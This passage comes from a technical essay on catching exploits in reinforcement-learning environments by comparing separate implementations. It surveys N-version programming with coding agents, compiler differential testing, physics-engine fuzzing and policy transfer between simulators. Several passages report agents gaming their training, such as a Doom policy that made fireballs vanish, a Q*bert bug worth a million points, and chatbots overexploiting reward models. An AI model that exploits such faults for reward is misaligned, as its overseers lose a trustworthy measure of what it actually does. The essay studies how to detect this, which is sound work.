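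The model can still guide the choice of a second implementation. Having different authors is not enough if both had to solve the same difficult subproblem and were likely to make similar mistakes. This could plausibly happen with two physics engines whose authors had to approximate the same hard-to-model contact between bodies. Engines that treat contact by different methods would be more likely to fail in different places.

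### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming stayed rare partly because N programs cost about N times as much as one. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap, and developers can also use these agents to write second versions of environments. So it matters whether programs written by different AI models share more or fewer faults than programs written by different people.

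In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using the original specification. They made 69 attempts with five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, covering 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

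Most of these programs were very reliable, and 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The excess was larger within each language. For example, two or more of the 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when fewer than three would be expected. Shape of Code gives slightly different totals for each language and reaches the same conclusion.

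Most of the trouble came from one geometric calculation. For two of the 15 conditions, the program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

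The published totals suggest that 18 of the 48 programs shared this mistake. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. If the 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, every group with at least two of them would fail on those inputs too. There are 5,406 such groups, and these failures alone would bring the average across all groups to 130.96 per group. Ron and colleagues report an average of 130.99, so the circle mistake seems to account for nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

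If a tester had one of those 18 programs and drew a second at random from the other 47, the second would have the same error 36% of the time. Choosing a second program in a different language wouldn't have helped much. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The result was similar for pairs from different agent systems. However, none of the admitted Codex programs failed, so using one of them as the second program would have exposed all of these errors.

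Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification left open which of two equivalent angles to compare and the rounding rule made the choice matter. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the condition, whether the points can fit in the circle, is clear enough and the programs got the geometry wrong. A clearer specification can prevent shared misreadings, but it won't necessarily stop several programmers from using the same wrong formula.

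Voting helped in both experiments, though not equally:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The coding agents' programs were better individually than the students', but they gained less from voting. Voting cut the average number of failures by a factor of about 18 for the students and three for the agents. Much of the agents' improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for the other 47 would be about 173. The students' programs also included one very bad one, but leaving it out still gives an average of about 360, roughly nine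 times their average with voting.

Both experiments use the same small problem, and Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. They then let groups of three or five programs vote, and measured how much of the possible benefit the groups got:

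effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability if independent − average reliability alone).

Here reliability is the chance of passing every test for a problem. An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting did as well as it would if the programs failed independently. Groups of three reached 0.43 and groups of five reached 0.44. Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

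The choice of model mattered most. When all the programs in a group came from one model, effectiveness was only 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Mixing languages helped a little, but changing the prompt made almost no difference. The calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Varying difficulty is a weaker explanation for the gap between one model and several, since all the groups faced the same problems.

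Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance rose from about 66% on ordinary inputs to 72% on edge cases. Exploits often involve extreme values, like the huge forces that overflowed in the aircraft-landing simulator, so the 66% figure may understate the overlap for exploits. However, programs with the same underlying mistake often failed on different inputs, as the students' cosine programs had. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from the same mistake of looking at a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring its layout.

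The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, and the stronger models in the set had less in common with the others. Today's best models might therefore write more independent programs. Using one model to write both implementations would still be a problem.

### Not independent, but useful

In a 1997 article that Ron and colleagues take as their guide, Les Hatton accepted that versions don't fail independently. He still concluded, from data on existing systems, that several average versions are considerably more reliable than one good one.

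Others doubt that the gain is worth the money. In *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, leepike (2009) agrees that voting improves reliability, but by far too little to compete with other ways of tolerating faults. The post cites Lui Sha, who concluded in 2001 that a project with limited time should almost always build one program carefully rather than build three and let them vote. Similarly, Nogueira and colleagues found that no combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while its pairing with GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.97.

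Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, say that diverse systems are more reliable, but only "on average". As they explain in a later review, some of the three-program systems that one could build from Knight and Leveson's programs were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A developer with one particular system can't tell from the average whether it is one of the less reliable ones.

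Much of this dispute doesn't matter for cross-checking. Spending the money on a more careful first environment would remove some bugs, but you can't tell from a single environment when an agent has found one that remains. The second implementation can be as buggy as the first, provided it is wrong in different places. The students' programs did well by that standard, and the coding agents' programs did less well.

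The counts of joint failures also somewhat overstate the problem for cross-checking. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected that two programs failing in different ways shouldn't count as a joint failure, because a voting system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson reject this because a flight-control system that produces no answer has also failed. But a tester comparing scores doesn't need an answer every time. An exploit stays hidden only if the second implementation's error also rewards it, and two implementations that fail on the same input may well fail in different ways.

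### When an agent searches for faults

All these figures come from test inputs that researchers drew at random or prepared in advance. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. An agent in training violates this assumption because it goes back to whatever raised its score. Once it has settled on a fault at some input x, the chance that a separately written implementation shares the fault is θ(x), which could be close to zero or one regardless of the average over all other inputs.

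There are two reasons to fear that θ is high at the inputs an optimizer would choose. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch mostly the unusual mistakes. If so, the bugs left in a well-tested environment are disproportionately ones that other programmers also make. Faults also overlap more on edge cases. However, an agent that trains in only one implementation has no incentive to prefer shared faults. It may just as well exploit a fault that no other implementation has, as seems to have happened with the Seaquest glitch. The question is open because none of these experiments measured θ at the inputs an optimizer would choose.

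Even if separately built programs rarely fail together, agents can encounter many joint failures during training. Two randomly chosen programs from the 1986 experiment failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, so a tester drawing random inputs would need about 77,000 on average to see a joint failure. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had played 380 million games when they learned box surfing. An event with the same odds in each game would have happened nearly 5,000 times by then, even if no agent was looking for it.

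Shared faults become more dangerous if the second implementation helps to determine the training score, or if developers keep only the policies that pass the comparison. Exploiting a fault in only one implementation then no longer benefits a policy, but exploiting a shared fault does as much as before, so the search shifts toward policies that exploit shared faults.

Language model training offers a close parallel. Developers often train a chatbot against a *reward model*, a neural network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot trained against one for long enough learns to write the kind of answer that the reward model overrates. A common remedy is an *ensemble*, in which several reward models grade each answer and the chatbot receives, for example, the average or the lowest score. The members'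 errors come from training rather than faulty code, but as with N-version programs, the question is whether the members fail on the same inputs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that separately trained reward models share some faults but not all. Reward models that performed about equally well on ordinary test data gave quite different scores once optimization had changed the chatbot's answers, so their disagreements were informative. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text, rather than differing only in the final stage. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because the members shared some errors that optimization could exploit. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, for example, the chatbots drifted toward writing their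 answers as lists.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got a more favorable result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment and trained the ensemble's members on its choices. When they sampled many answers and picked the best by a cautious combination of the members' scores, the harm from overoptimization almost disappeared. With reinforcement learning, the ensemble reduced the harm, and a small penalty for drifting from the original chatbot prevented the rest.

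The two results are compatible. An ensemble can correct an error that only some members make, such as one caused by chance in training, but not an error that every member has learned from the same data. Similarly, a majority vote among three programs can't correct a wrong formula that two of them use.

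## Differential testing: finding faults by comparing implementations

Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a 28th program, which they trusted to give the right answers. Testers seldom have such a program. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behavior the "test oracle problem". An oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. Differential testing avoids part of the problem, because a tester needs no oracle to notice that two programs disagree.

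### The procedure

The usual reference is the 1998 paper by McKeeman, who tested compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL and credits a colleague, Andy Payne, with starting the work. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a machine. The C language suits the method because it has a published standard and many separately written compilers. A test goes through five steps:

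1. *Generate an input.* Here the input is itself a C program, written at random. Compilers reject random characters almost at once, so McKeeman's group built better generators in stages. The best ones wrote programs that obeyed the rules of C and printed enough of their results for a difference to show.
2. *Run it in every implementation.* Each compiler translates the program, and a computer runs the translation.
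3. *Compare the results.* A crash, an endless loop or a different output makes the program a candidate for a closer look.
4. *Reduce the disagreeing case.* A tool deletes a statement or changes a constant to 1, and keeps the change if the problem is still there. With 23 kinds of change, programs of 500 to 600 lines shrank to a few lines, often after more than 10,000 compilations.
5. *Decide which implementation is wrong.* With three or more compilers, the odd one out is the first suspect. With two, somebody has to read the short program and the standard.

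The last step may find no fault in any implementation. Before attributing a disagreement to a compiler, McKeeman's tool reran the test program with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if the program had broken a rule of C. Real bugs were usually in one of the compilers that DIGITAL was using for comparison. Similarly, if an agent's score falls in the second implementation of its environment, the cause may be a bug in that implementation, which would also be a false alarm.

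Unlike ordinary differential testing, cross-checking uses the agent's own behavior as the test input, and training has already pushed that behavior toward whatever scores well. Reducing a failure to the part that causes it is also harder, since one trial can contain thousands of actions. In the Mega Man dispute, an emulator developer traced the failed replay by hand to one badly timed interrupt.

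### Csmith and the C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed that differential testing can find many compiler bugs. Their generator, Csmith, writes random C programs that end by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the program's variables. An error almost anywhere in the program's calculations changes the checksum.

Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. For example, the GCC that came with one version of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Ubuntu's developers had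 patched GCC heavily, and the unpatched version didn't have the bug.

These compilers had all been through large fixed test suites. Csmith combined features of C in ways that people rarely do, so it found bugs that the suites had missed. Agents in training also try things that no tester would think of, although for a different reason.

Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is there to prevent false alarms. The C standard of the time lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, which leave a program with no fixed meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose. Csmith has to avoid the first group and keep the second from affecting the program's output. *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011), from the developers of the C analysis tool Frama-C, reports that development versions of Csmith generated some programs that compiled and ran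 normally but had no defined meaning. The developers noticed this while using Csmith to test Frama-C.

Even valid C programs may print different results on machines with different integer sizes, so Yang and colleagues compared compilers only within groups that made the same choices about such details. They could do this because the C standard lists those choices. Physics engines and games have no such common standard, so a tester comparing two of them has to find out during testing which differences are legitimate.

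CompCert served as a kind of control because its developers have proved mathematically that its central stages translate correctly. Csmith found bugs in the unproved parts, and the developers responded partly by extending the proof. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had not found the kind of central-stage errors in CompCert that it had found in every other compiler it tested.

Coding agents can write extra versions of a program cheaply, so testers can use differential testing on more kinds of software. Shape of Code mentions a 2026 paper in which language models wrote 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. Testers still have to decide which outputs to compare. All 34 engines should agree on which moves are legal, because the rules of chess determine that, but two correct engines can choose different moves because the rules don't determine which move is best.

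### When agreement means little

A differential test misses a fault if every program gives the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think such a case unlikely, because they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. That is a much better record than the students' programs had in 1986. The researchers' explanation is that most compiler bugs arise while the compiler works on its own internal form of the program, and these forms differ greatly between compilers.

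The checksum probably helped as well, because it can take so many values that two unrelated mistakes will hardly ever produce the same one. If the programs answered only yes or no, any two that were wrong on the same input would agree. A tester therefore learns less from agreement when comparing only "passed" or "failed" than when comparing detailed results.

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a surprising result in implementation A comes from a bug or is genuine. Let s be the chance that B shows the same wrong result if A is wrong, and assume that B always agrees when A is right. After the two agree,

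P(A is wrong) = s / (1 + s).

Agreement lowers the tester's suspicion from 50% to about 2% when s = 0.018, the average for the students' programs, but only to about 26% when s = 0.36, the figure for the coding agents' circle mistake. If both implementations contain the same faulty library and the result depends on that library, s is 1 and agreement leaves the suspicion at 50%.

Many companies compare programs that are bound to have many bugs in common. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, studied the practice at Google, where engineers run two versions of a system on the same input. This is a good way to notice that a change has broken something, but the versions share most of their code, so an old bug that nobody has touched will be in both.

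### Correct programs that disagree

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, describe the opposite problem, in which two programs disagree even though neither is faulty. It arises when programs make decisions by comparing numbers calculated with limited precision.

Suppose a grader gives a bonus to a robot that has moved more than one meter, and the robot takes ten steps of 0.1 meters each. One team's program adds up the ten steps. The other team's program multiplies the length of a step by ten. Computers normally store numbers in binary, where 0.1 has no exact form, so both programs start from a number that is very slightly off. *Comparing floating point numbers 2012 edition* (2012), a blog post on computer arithmetic, gives the results of these two calculations in a common format with about seven digits of accuracy:

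| Method | Result | More than 1? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 0.1 ten times | 1.000000119 | Yes |
| Multiply 0.1 by 10 | 1.000000000 | No |

Only the first program gives the bonus. In exact arithmetic the robot has moved one meter and hasn't earned it, but the first program is as accurate as anyone could expect from the format. The specification sets how far the robot must go and leaves the method of adding up the distance to the programmer.

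A tolerance doesn't solve the problem. If both programs required more than 1.00001 meters, results of 1.0000099 and 1.0000101 would still fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Rounding to fewer digits has the same weakness, because two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of the point where rounding up begins. Brilliant and colleagues show that nobody can guarantee consistent decisions when programs compare the results of such calculations. Correct programs may then give completely different outputs, and a voting system may find no majority even though none of its programs has failed.

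This is rare for a single comparison. If the distances are spread evenly over ten meters and the two programs differ by 0.0000001 meters, a threshold falls between their results once in 100 million comparisons. But a physics engine makes many comparisons, because it checks which bodies are touching at each time step. With 10,000 checks in a trial, two correct engines would make a different decision in about one trial in 10,000. The chance is much higher for a policy that stays close to a threshold, like the crouching walker that grazes the floor at nearly every step.

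The problem can also occur within a single program. Jackson's *Extended Precision Problem* describes a simulation in which hard spheres moved at random until they just touched. Several parts of the code compared the distance between two spheres with the distance at which they touch. The code relied on that comparison always giving the same result, which wasn't guaranteed.

### Why physics makes this worse

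Small differences often stay small in ordinary arithmetic, so McKeeman could ignore most rounding differences by having the test programs print only a few digits. In many physical systems, however, small differences grow.

Imagine a ball bouncing among fixed round posts. If it hits a post slightly off the expected point, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next post the error is larger. Suppose each bounce doubles the gap between the ball's positions in two simulations. If the gap starts at g₀, then after n bounces it is

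gₙ = g₀ × 2ⁿ.

With g₀ = 0.000000119 meters, the size of the rounding difference in the table, the gap reaches one meter after 23 bounces. Greater precision only delays this, since a format with about 16 digits would start with a gap near 2⁻⁵² meters and reach one meter after about 52 bounces.

Physics engines also differ by much more than rounding, because there are several accepted ways to calculate each time step. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) points out that the implicit Euler method drains energy from the simulated system, while the symplectic Euler method preserves it. For a weight on a spring, the implicit method divides the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where ω measures how fast the spring oscillates and h is the length of the step. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, each step divides the energy by 1.01, so only 37% is left after one simulated second, or 100 steps.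 An engine using the symplectic method would keep nearly all of it. A robot with springy legs could therefore hop well in one engine and sink to a halt in the other, even though both teams had programmed their chosen method correctly.

So comparing two engines step by step makes little sense over long runs. Testers have to compare outcomes, such as whether the robot crossed the room, and average them over many trials, because one different contact can decide whether the robot falls. Averages hide faults that barely affect the score, but this matters little for finding exploits. The damped spring is a worse problem, because averaging doesn't remove a difference that goes the same way in every trial. That bias matters most when testers move a whole policy to another simulator.

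### Checking one implementation against itself

Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. The tester runs it on two related inputs and checks a relation that should hold between the outputs. For example, the sine of 37.2 degrees equals the sine of 142.8 degrees, so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. Similarly, turning a simulated robot and its surroundings by 90 degrees on a level floor shouldn't change how far the robot walks on average.

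Xiao and colleagues chose this method after rejecting differential testing. In a preliminary study, they found that they could not compare the outputs of different engines, because of the engines' time-stepping methods and because engines use different equations for the same material. They call their tool, PHYFU, a *fuzzer*, a program that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. They reserve "metamorphic" for methods that transform existing inputs, though PHYFU does check a relation between two runs of one engine.

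The relation comes from a mathematical result. In a system without friction or chaos, and with the same forces acting, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. PHYFU uses this as follows. It runs the engine from one starting state and records where everything ends up. Then it changes the starting state slightly and tries to bring the final state back to the recorded one by adjusting the new start. To do this it relies on the engine's gradients, which are estimates of how a small change at the start would affect the end. Some recent engines calculate these to speed up training. There are three possible results:

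- The final states match, and so do the starting states. The engine passes.
- The final states match, but the starting states are clearly different. The error is in the simulated motion.
- The final states never match, however long PHYFU keeps adjusting. The error is in the gradients.

Xiao and colleagues tested Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Each engine simulated a group of bouncing balls and one scene of its own, such as a robot arm or a jumping elastic object. They ran 10,000 inputs for each of the eight combinations of engine and scene, and 5,932 of the 80,000 inputs (about 7.4%) triggered an error. They list 341 of these as possible false alarms because they showed no clearly wrong pattern.

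Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so there are far fewer bugs than inputs that trigger them. With help from the engines' developers, the researchers had traced seven bugs by the time they wrote, and the developers had fixed two. In Nimble, when several objects collided at once, the engine applied each push twice and doubled the system's momentum. Brax detected contacts only at the end of each time step, although objects can meet at any moment within it. Brax's developers called this one of the big problems "plaguing most simulators", and a user had already complained of poor training results caused by it.

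If they are right about that, a second engine could easily have the same weakness, and comparing the two might not reveal it. A check like PHYFU's still can, because it doesn't depend on another engine being correct. But if an engine made gravity 10% too strong, PHYFU would find no error, because different starts would still lead to different ends and the gradients would be consistent with the wrong gravity. Comparing the engine with a correct one would expose the mistake.

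PHYFU is also limited by its assumption that there is no friction. Xiao and colleagues consider this setting common in practice, but walking robots need friction. Colliding balls are a standard example of chaos, so in long runs PHYFU might fail to match the final states even when the gradients are correct. The inputs must also be physically possible. When the researchers chose a robot arm's starting angles at random, more than 70% of the resulting poses were impossible, such as those with the hand below the floor, and Brax simulated them without a warning. PHYFU therefore starts from a state that a person has checked and runs the engine forward to collect more.

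The researchers trained no agents on the faulty inputs, so the 7.4% does not estimate how often an agent would find a bug that increases its reward. Testing the engine also doesn't cover everything built on it. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 500 video clips of faulty physics, mostly from games, and sorted the faults into 17 kinds. They argue that fuzzing like PHYFU's struggles with faults that arise from the game's rules, the engine and the player's actions in combination. They instead had AI models watch the clips. The best method, which used a Gemini model that is now several generations old, judged 69.2% of clips correctly in a set where half were faulty.

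### N-variant systems

Programmers can also make a second version that differs from the first in one chosen respect, and then work out exactly what a comparison will catch. Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) used this idea in *N-Variant Systems* to defend servers against intruders. John Knight, of the 1986 experiment, was a co-author.

In an N-variant system, a tool automatically generates two or more variants of one program that behave identically on ordinary inputs. Each variant receives every request, and a monitor compares their behavior. If they diverge, the monitor treats this as a sign of attack, blocks the output and restarts the variants.

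In one design, the two variants keep their data and code in separate ranges of memory addresses, so no address is valid in both. If an attack depends on the program using a particular address supplied by the attacker, at least one variant crashes and the monitor detects it. This works even if the attacker knows how the variants work. Earlier defenses rearranged memory at random and failed once an attacker discovered the arrangement.

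The guarantee, which N-version programming does not offer, rests on two conditions. All variants must remain in equivalent states on normal inputs, and any attack in the given class that takes over one variant must put another into a state that the monitor treats as an alarm. If both hold, the monitor detects every attack in that class, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

But the guarantee covers only the chosen class. Separating the addresses does not stop an attack that uses relative positions in memory, since those are the same in both variants. Each further class needs its own variation, and *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues) later added one for certain attacks that corrupt data. The guarantee also excludes mistakes in the program's logic, because the tool copies them into every variant. Variants of the Q\*bert cartridge program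 made in this way would almost certainly all have kept the bug that gave the agent its million points.

The conditions are also hard to meet in full. A monitor that inspected every instruction would be far too slow, so Cox and colleagues compared the variants only when they made system calls. Their first version ran the variants on separate machines, where harmless differences, such as a time stamp on a web page, could trigger false alarms. They removed most of these by running both variants on one machine and giving them the same results from the operating system. With the separated addresses, a fully loaded web server handled about half as much traffic as before.

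Cox and colleagues also describe earlier projects that are closer to cross-checking. These projects sent the same requests to two separately written web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, and treated large differences in the responses as likely attacks. One project compared only the servers' status codes, so it would have missed an attack that changed the contents of a page. Another compared the pages themselves and needed an algorithm to separate suspicious differences from harmless ones, because the servers' pages differ even on ordinary requests. However, separately written servers can expose attacks on an application's logic, which automatically generated variants can't. Cox and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running two variants of Apache alongside IIS. Comparing the variants would be guaranteed to catch one class of attack, and adding IIS might catch some of the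 rest.

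## Running one trained policy in two simulators

Several research groups have run trained policies in a second simulator, mostly for reasons other than catching exploits. Their results are the most direct test of the third premise, that a strategy scores about equally well in both implementations if it exploits no bugs.

### Learned simulators

Exploitation is easiest to see in *learned simulators*, which use a neural network instead of programmed rules. The network learns from recordings to predict what happens next, then continues from its own predictions. It is meant to behave like the recorded system, so a wrong prediction is a fault. The original system can serve as the second implementation, as a console does for an emulator.

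In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned version of a small scenario from the game Doom. The player stands at one end of a room and dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from the other end. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the learned game and ran it in the real one.

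A setting called the temperature controls how random the network's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and averaged each policy's real scores over 100 games. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
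| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored almost perfectly in the learned game but kept only about 9% of that score in the real one, slightly less than random play earns. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did, so the policy had nothing to dodge or learn. Its score depended entirely on this fault, which it hadn't needed to search for.

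In other early runs, the policy found a way to move that kept the monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, it moved so that the fireball went out. Dharna and colleagues, retelling the case, note that players can't put out fireballs in the real game. The policy also received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

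More randomness made such tricks less reliable. It also made the learned game harder than the real one, which is why the policy trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in training. The policy trained at 1.00 scored 24% lower in the real game than in training. It may have exploited errors in some training games, or it may have exploited none and scored lower because the real game was somewhat different. The average scores aren't enough to tell which.

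In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found a starker gap with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a published network that predicts the robot's next state 50 times a second from its last 32 states and the commands to its 12 joints. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three copies on the 200 seconds of recorded simulated walking that its developers had released, and then trained a policy to walk inside each copy. For comparison, Singh built a model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo, the physics engine that OpenAI used for hide-and-seek.

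With the three policies trained in learned simulators, the robot fell over in at most one trial in 512 inside those simulators but in all 80 trials in MuJoCo. The policies' training scores did not indicate this problem. They scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their own simulators, while a policy trained in the simulator the developers released scored 2.07, and the robot fell in only 10% of its MuJoCo trials.

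Singh traces the failure to the recordings. None of their 10,000 time steps shows a fall, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The recordings also cover only 21 combinations of walking speed and turning rate, and just 12.8% of the commands used in training were close to one of them. The policies therefore drifted into motions unlike those in the recordings, with states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a good walking policy. Singh calls the result "model exploitation in a concrete form".

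Singh required in advance that the developers' own walking policy work in the hand-built MuJoCo robot, because 80 falls would prove little if that robot couldn't walk at all. The developers' policy fell in 1 of 80 trials, so a wrongly connected joint or an impossible floor probably didn't cause the falls. Short training explains some of them but not a fall in every trial, since the best policies that Singh trained for the same time in the released simulator fell in 31% to 45% of trials. The experiment covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh ran nothing on hardware.

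### Two physics engines

Results from hand-programmed simulators are much harder to interpret. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* covers five standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (in two versions), balancing a double pole, and running with a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The researchers used seven common algorithms, two or three per task. For each combination of task, algorithm and physics engine, they trained 100 policies that differed only in their random seed, then ran each policy 100 times in every engine that had the task.

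Four of the tasks existed in both MuJoCo and Bullet, another widely used engine. The table gives average scores for three of them. The abbreviations are the names of training algorithms.

| Task | Trained in Bullet, run in Bullet | Trained in Bullet, run in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, run in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, run in Bullet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole, TD3 | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
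| Pole, SAC | 153 | 2 | 199 | 130 |
| Pole, DDPG | 175 | 6 | 17 | 105 |
| Double pole, DDPG | 1,488 | 112 | 1,762 | 401 |
| Double pole, PPO | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Ant, TD3 | 2,012 | −1,407 | 600 | 345 |
| Ant, SAC | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

Policies trained in Bullet never kept more than 8% of their score in MuJoCo, while policies trained in MuJoCo usually kept more than half of theirs in Bullet. The researchers conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from.

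The study doesn't show that the Bullet policies exploited bugs, although a tester who applied the argument for cross-checking mechanically would conclude that they all did. The researchers didn't examine what the policies were doing, and they suggest only that the engines implement the dynamics differently. Some of the scores can be explained by differences in the inputs. In Bullet's version of the ant, most of the input variables are placeholders, so a policy trained there has never had to use them, but in MuJoCo it receives real values. The argument's fourth premise therefore fails, and it would fail even if neither engine had any bugs.

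Results on cartpole, the other version of the pole task, also suggest an ordinary mismatch between simulators. The score depends on how long the pole stays up, so a policy with full marks has done what the programmers wanted, and an exploit seems to offer little extra. Yet policies trained in Bullet with the PPO algorithm dropped from 195 points to 25 and 13 in the two other implementations, and policies trained in those implementations scored only 18 and 23 in Bullet. Failure in both directions is more likely to come from a difference in settings or conventions, such as the strength of a push, than from separate exploits in each program.

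Scores can also rise in the second simulator. In the pole task, the DDPG policies trained in MuJoCo scored six times as much in Bullet as in MuJoCo, and the SAC policies for the ant scored three times as much. A bug in MuJoCo that earned points couldn't cause this increase. Bullet's versions of these tasks may be easier, or may give more points for the same behavior.

The results for TD3 and SAC on the pole task are the most suggestive. Policies trained in MuJoCo did fairly well in Bullet, so the inputs and actions seem to be connected sensibly, at least in that direction. The policies trained in Bullet must have depended on something that MuJoCo lacks. This could be a bug, or Bullet's programmers could have intended a gentler response to each push.

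Testing a single policy could overstate or understate how well policies transfer between simulators. The 100 policies trained with PPO on the double pole in MuJoCo nearly all did well there, but their scores in Bullet ranged from about 650 to 1,750.

### Translated environments

Much of this mismatch disappears if the second implementation has to copy the first exactly. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent rewrite five environments in faster languages. They were a Game Boy emulator, a simulator of Pokémon battles, a Pokémon card game, the paddle game Pong and the running cheetah. Their aim was to speed up training, but they also needed to know whether each translation behaved like the original, and they checked this at four levels:

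1. *Components.* Tests check each part of the translation separately.
2. *Interactions.* Tests check that the parts work together.
3. *Whole episodes.* Both versions start from the same random numbers and receive the same actions, and a program compares every observation and reward over 100 episodes.
4. *Policies.* Karten and colleagues train policies in each version and run them in both.

After a failure at any level, the agent repairs the code. For the Pokémon battles, the largest translation, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests 24% and whole episodes 8%. These add up to 100%, so running the policies revealed no bugs that the earlier levels had missed.

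The lower levels were also better at locating a fault. With only whole-episode comparisons, the agent failed to produce a working translation of the cheetah in 42 attempts. It could see that the motion was wrong, but not that one of the forces had the wrong sign. Component tests exposed such errors at once, and with all the levels the agent needed five attempts. Comparing total scores gives even less information than comparing whole episodes.

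On the fourth level, most pairs of scores were nearly identical. Policies trained in the translated Pong averaged 28.23 points there and 28.22 in the original. Those trained in the translated Pokémon battles won 40.6% of their games in both versions. Karten and colleagues counted two versions as equivalent if a statistical test put the difference in scores within a margin fixed for each environment, and they report that all five environments passed. The cheetah's pass is doubtful because policies trained in its translation averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the original, a difference of 107, which exceeds the margin of 100.

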